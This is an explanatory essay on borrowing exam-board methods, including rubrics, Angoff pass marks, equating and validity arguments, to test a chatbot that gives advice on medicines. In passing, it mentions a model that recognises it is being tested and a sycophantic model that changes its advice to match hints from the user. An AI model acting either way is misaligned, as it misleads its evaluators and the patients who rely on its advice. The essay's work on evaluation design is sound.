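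OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores replies to 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. Each criterion in a rubric adds or subtracts points, and HealthBench uses a language model to check which criteria a reply meets. This is a big improvement on asking which reply someone prefers, because it shows what a reply got right or wrong. But a reply can lose points for a dangerous statement and regain them elsewhere, so a good average score is weak evidence of safety.

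Even with a clear rubric, scorers need practice. A team can have several pharmacists score the same 50 answers, compare their marks and discuss the largest differences before they score anything that counts. Later batches should include a few answers whose marks the team has already agreed on, to show whether anyone has become stricter. A statistical model can adjust the marks of scorers who remain harsher than others.

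### When experts compare answers instead

Some qualities are hard to put in a rubric. Pharmacists may recognise a clear, tactful explanation without being able to list what makes it so. Schools have the same problem with essays, and some use comparative judgement, in which trained judges, usually teachers, see two scripts at a time and decide which is better. The Bradley–Terry model or a similar one turns their decisions into a score for each script.

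Researchers often report reliabilities above 0.8 for this method, but Tom Bramley, of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, found that adaptive pairing inflates the figure. Adaptive pairing matches scripts that have done about equally well so far, which saves judges from making obvious choices. Suppose 16 scripts are equally good and judges choose at random. After four rounds of adaptive pairing, one script will have won every time, and three of its wins will be against scripts that were unbeaten until then. The formula gives it extra credit for beating strong opponents, although their earlier wins were only luck. This spreads the scores out, and the reliability calculation treats the spread as real differences between scripts. To get an accurate figure, organisers can split the judges into two groups, have each group compare the scripts separately and check whether the two sets of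 scores agree.

Arena also pairs similar models more often, but its leading models receive thousands of votes each, so a few lucky early wins matter much less. The more important difference is that Arena's visitors bring their own questions and standards, while in a school all the scripts usually answer the same question and the judges share an idea of good work. School organisers can also check whether one judge keeps disagreeing with the rest. Agreement among trained judges is therefore better evidence of a common standard, though they may still share a bias towards long or confident answers.

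GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to the school method. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work on a realistic task with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. If pharmacists did this for advice on medicines, the health service would learn whether the model's answers are as good as a pharmacist's, which is more useful than knowing it beats another model. But every loss counts the same. A model could win 55 of 100 comparisons because it writes more clearly, and lose five of the other 45 because its advice was dangerous.

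### Setting a pass mark

Neither a ranking nor a percentage shows whether a system is good enough. Exam boards often set a pass mark with the Angoff method, which Zieky and Perie describe in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. A panel of experts first agrees on what a borderline test-taker is like, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every member then estimates how many of 100 borderline test-takers would answer correctly. The members discuss large disagreements and may change their estimates. Each member's estimates, divided by 100 and added up, give that member's pass mark, and the panel's pass mark is usually the average of these.

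In this invented example, three pharmacists set a pass mark for five tasks.

| Task | Pharmacist 1 | Pharmacist 2 | Pharmacist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain when to take a common painkiller | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Notice that two cold remedies contain the same drug | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Ask about pregnancy before suggesting a remedy | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correct a parent's mistake about a child's dose | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
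| Recognise an overdose and send the person to hospital | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Pass mark out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 3.75 |

The average is 4.07 out of 5, or 81%. If the panel's estimates for all 400 tasks had the same average, the pass mark would be about 325.

Panel members can disagree much more than this. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) asked ten teachers at a medical school to set a pass mark for the same 120-question exam. All ten had trained for the task, but their marks ranged from 59% to 81%, with an average of 69% and a standard error of about 2.3 points. Five language models produced almost the same average and agreed with each other more closely. Models are therefore an easy way to check a panel's arithmetic, but they may agree because they learned from similar text. They also shouldn't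 be used to decide how much risk patients must accept.

*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* objects to the method itself, calling it practically impossible to estimate how often a barely acceptable candidate would answer each question correctly. This is even harder with AI, because teachers have met many students who nearly failed, but few pharmacists have experience with borderline chatbots, and models sometimes fail tasks that people find easy. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, propose asking how important it is to know the answer rather than how hard the question is. This suits a test about medicines better, because a model should recognise an overdose whether or not borderline models usually do.

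Pharmacists could instead read a sample of advice from 30 versions of various models, without seeing their test scores, and pick out the versions whose advice is only just acceptable. Zieky and Perie describe setting the pass mark at the median score of such a group. The pharmacists would be judging real advice rather than an imaginary adviser, but they might not find enough borderline models.

An overall pass mark of 81% would allow a model to fail every question about overdoses. Zieky and Perie distinguish compensatory scoring, where strengths make up for weaknesses, from conjunctive scoring, where a test-taker must pass each part. The chatbot needs a separate rule for safety, such as no dangerous answers in 300 tasks. A model that gives one dangerous answer in 100 would pass only 5% of the time. But a model that gives one in 1,000 would fail 26% of the time, even though it easily meets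 the claim.

Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. Zieky and Perie say that for airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail clearly does more harm than failing someone who deserves to pass. The same seems true here, since the developer can improve the model and try again. But the health service should limit the number of attempts. If the developer could submit the one-in-100 model ten times, with new questions each time, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. The same selection effect inflates the best score among many private variants on Arena.

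### Keeping the next version comparable

The 400 questions won't stay secret forever, so the exam board will have to write new ones. If the new questions are easier, a model might pass only because it took the test later. *Linking and Equating I* (Kolen, 1988) describes equating, the method exam boards use to adjust scores for the difficulty of the version each student took.

The simplest way to equate two versions of a test is to give both to the same test-takers. Suppose ten models average 78% on the old version and 72% on the new one. The new version is then about six points harder, so a pass mark of 81% on the old version becomes 75% on the new one. People get tired or learn from the first version they take, so exam boards often have half the group take the versions in the opposite order. A model that starts each conversation afresh has neither problem, so equating is easier for AI than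 for people.

This no longer works once developers have withdrawn the older models. The board can then put the same set of questions, called an anchor, in both versions. Suppose the older models averaged 70% on the old version and 60% on the anchor, while today's models average 74% on the new version and 70% on the anchor. Today's models did ten points better on the anchor, so they would probably have scored about 80% on the old version. Their 74% therefore suggests that the new version is about six points harder, even though the raw averages make it look four points easier.

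The anchor has to stay secret. If its questions leak into training data, today's models will do better on them without having become better advisers. The board would then overestimate how hard the new version is and lower the pass mark, which would help even the models that never saw the leaked questions.

*Linking and Equating II*, a training module for exam designers, stresses that equating corrects only for minor differences in difficulty. If the new version added photographs of pill packets, it would test another skill, and no adjustment could make the two scores mean the same thing. The board could still report how the results are related, but it would need new evidence for the pass mark.

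### From the score to the decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that a developer should set out every step between a test result and its use, then check whether each step is plausible. The table applies the four main steps of his validity argument to the chatbot.

| Step | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect how safe and useful the answers are | The rubric rewards warnings even when they don't apply |
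| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on other questions from the blueprint | Many tasks are rewordings of each other, or the model saw them in training |
| Extrapolation | A model that does well on the test also advises real users well | Users leave out facts or misread the reply, or the model recognises the test |
| Decision | Offering models that pass does more good than harm | Users stop seeing a doctor, or the developer changes the model after the test |

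A strong result at one step can't make up for a weak result at a later one. More scorers and more questions help with scoring and generalisation, which are the easiest steps to study. For this chatbot, the argument is most likely to fail at extrapolation, because scorers read the answer but never see what the user does with it.

To check, researchers could give 300 people a realistic problem and a set of medicine packets, let them consult the chatbot, and record what they would take. If 95% of the chatbot's answers are right but users act correctly on only 80% of those, about 76% of people would choose correctly because of good advice. Researchers would also need to test a similar group that has only the leaflets in the packets. If 80% of that group chose correctly, the chatbot would probably make people's choices worse, despite its high test score.

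According to Kane, more ambitious claims need more support. The developer can therefore make the test easier to defend by claiming less, for example that the model can draft replies for a pharmacist to check. That claim needs less evidence about how the public reads the model's answers, but it would need evidence that busy pharmacists notice the model's mistakes.

### How far do real benchmarks go?

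In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how the designers had defined, built and defended each one.

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
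| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

AI tests fairly often define what they measure, but nearly half of the definitions covered disputed concepts such as harmlessness. Practice falls furthest short of an exam board's in the later steps. Without an uncertainty estimate, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference. Choosing convenient tasks also has hidden effects. Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

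Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance), which limits the review's own reliability. The review also covers only papers from 2024 or earlier, so it predates HealthBench and GDPval. Both do better in several ways, particularly expert involvement and realistic tasks, but neither sets a pass mark for a particular use.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, resemble an exam board's grade descriptions. They describe five levels of ability on each of nine scales, such as language and problem solving, and experts judge which level current AI has reached. The levels help governments follow overall progress because they describe what AI can do, which a benchmark percentage does not. But the health service couldn't use a high level in language to approve a chatbot for advice on medicines, because that level doesn't show whether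 the chatbot's advice would be correct.

### When there is no right answer

Some questions about medicines have no correct answer. If a drug relieves pain but causes drowsiness, whether to take it depends on how much each matters to the patient. For such questions, *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) suggests borrowing methods from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. The economists can't check the answers against a price, so they check whether the answers change when they should.

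Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy that would raise its taxes. They varied the household's income, the size of the improvement, the area it covered and the tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year. A sensible adviser should recommend the policy less often as the tax rises, and value it more when it achieves more or the household is richer.

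Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons they put a lower value on improving a whole region than on making the same improvements in only one part of it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test the researchers could score, but their valuations were about four and six times the average among people who took the original survey.

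Alexander and Kling acknowledge that consistent answers may still be wrong. A model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income. Their questions always listed "No" before "Yes", so Haiku's answers may partly reflect a habit of choosing the last option. When they had earlier asked Haiku for the highest acceptable tax, its typical answers were all below $3,000, which suggests the format of the question affected the result.

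A model's advice about the painkiller should become less favourable as the drowsiness gets worse, especially for someone who drives for a living. It shouldn't change because the user hints at the answer they want. These checks could expose a careless or sycophantic model with little effort, and they don't require experts to agree on the best choice. But the warfarin question still needs a rubric, because a model could answer it consistently and be dangerously wrong.

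### Who pays, and who writes the rubric?

Building a test this way is slow. Zieky and Perie estimate that setting pass marks for reading and mathematics in six school grades would take 312 days of panel members' time and 96 days of staff time. The chatbot needs only one panel, so 13 pharmacists meeting for two days would use 26 days of panel members' time. Scoring takes more time in the long run. If two pharmacists spend five minutes each on every answer, 400 answers take about 67 hours of their time per model. A health service choosing between three chatbots can spare that time, but a developer testing a new version every week probably can't. The developer could have a language model score most of the answers and ask pharmacists to check a sample from each version.

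The tasks will also go out of date as they leak, models improve and medical advice changes. A test that took a year to build might be useful for only a few months, but the claim, the blueprint and the scoring rules should last much longer than the questions. Zieky says evidence-centred design takes more time at first but makes it easier to write equivalent versions later. This suits a permanent organisation that keeps renewing one test better than researchers who publish a benchmark and move on. Liu and colleagues warn that the extra work could discourage people from building benchmarks, and that busy designers may treat the framework as a checklist.

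Spending more on the test won't settle what the rubric should reward. A pharmacist may want the chatbot to send anyone with an unusual symptom to a doctor. A patient who would wait three weeks for an appointment may prefer a direct answer, even with some risk. The developer may favour whichever rubric its model does best on, and OpenAI, which created HealthBench and GDPval, also sells models that are evaluated on them. Zieky and Perie say that people with different values will set different pass marks and that no method can show who is right.

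The health service can at least show where pharmacists and patients disagree by asking each group to write its own rubric, scoring the same answers with both and publishing the results. If a model passes only one rubric, the health service has to choose between the two groups' priorities and should explain its choice publicly.
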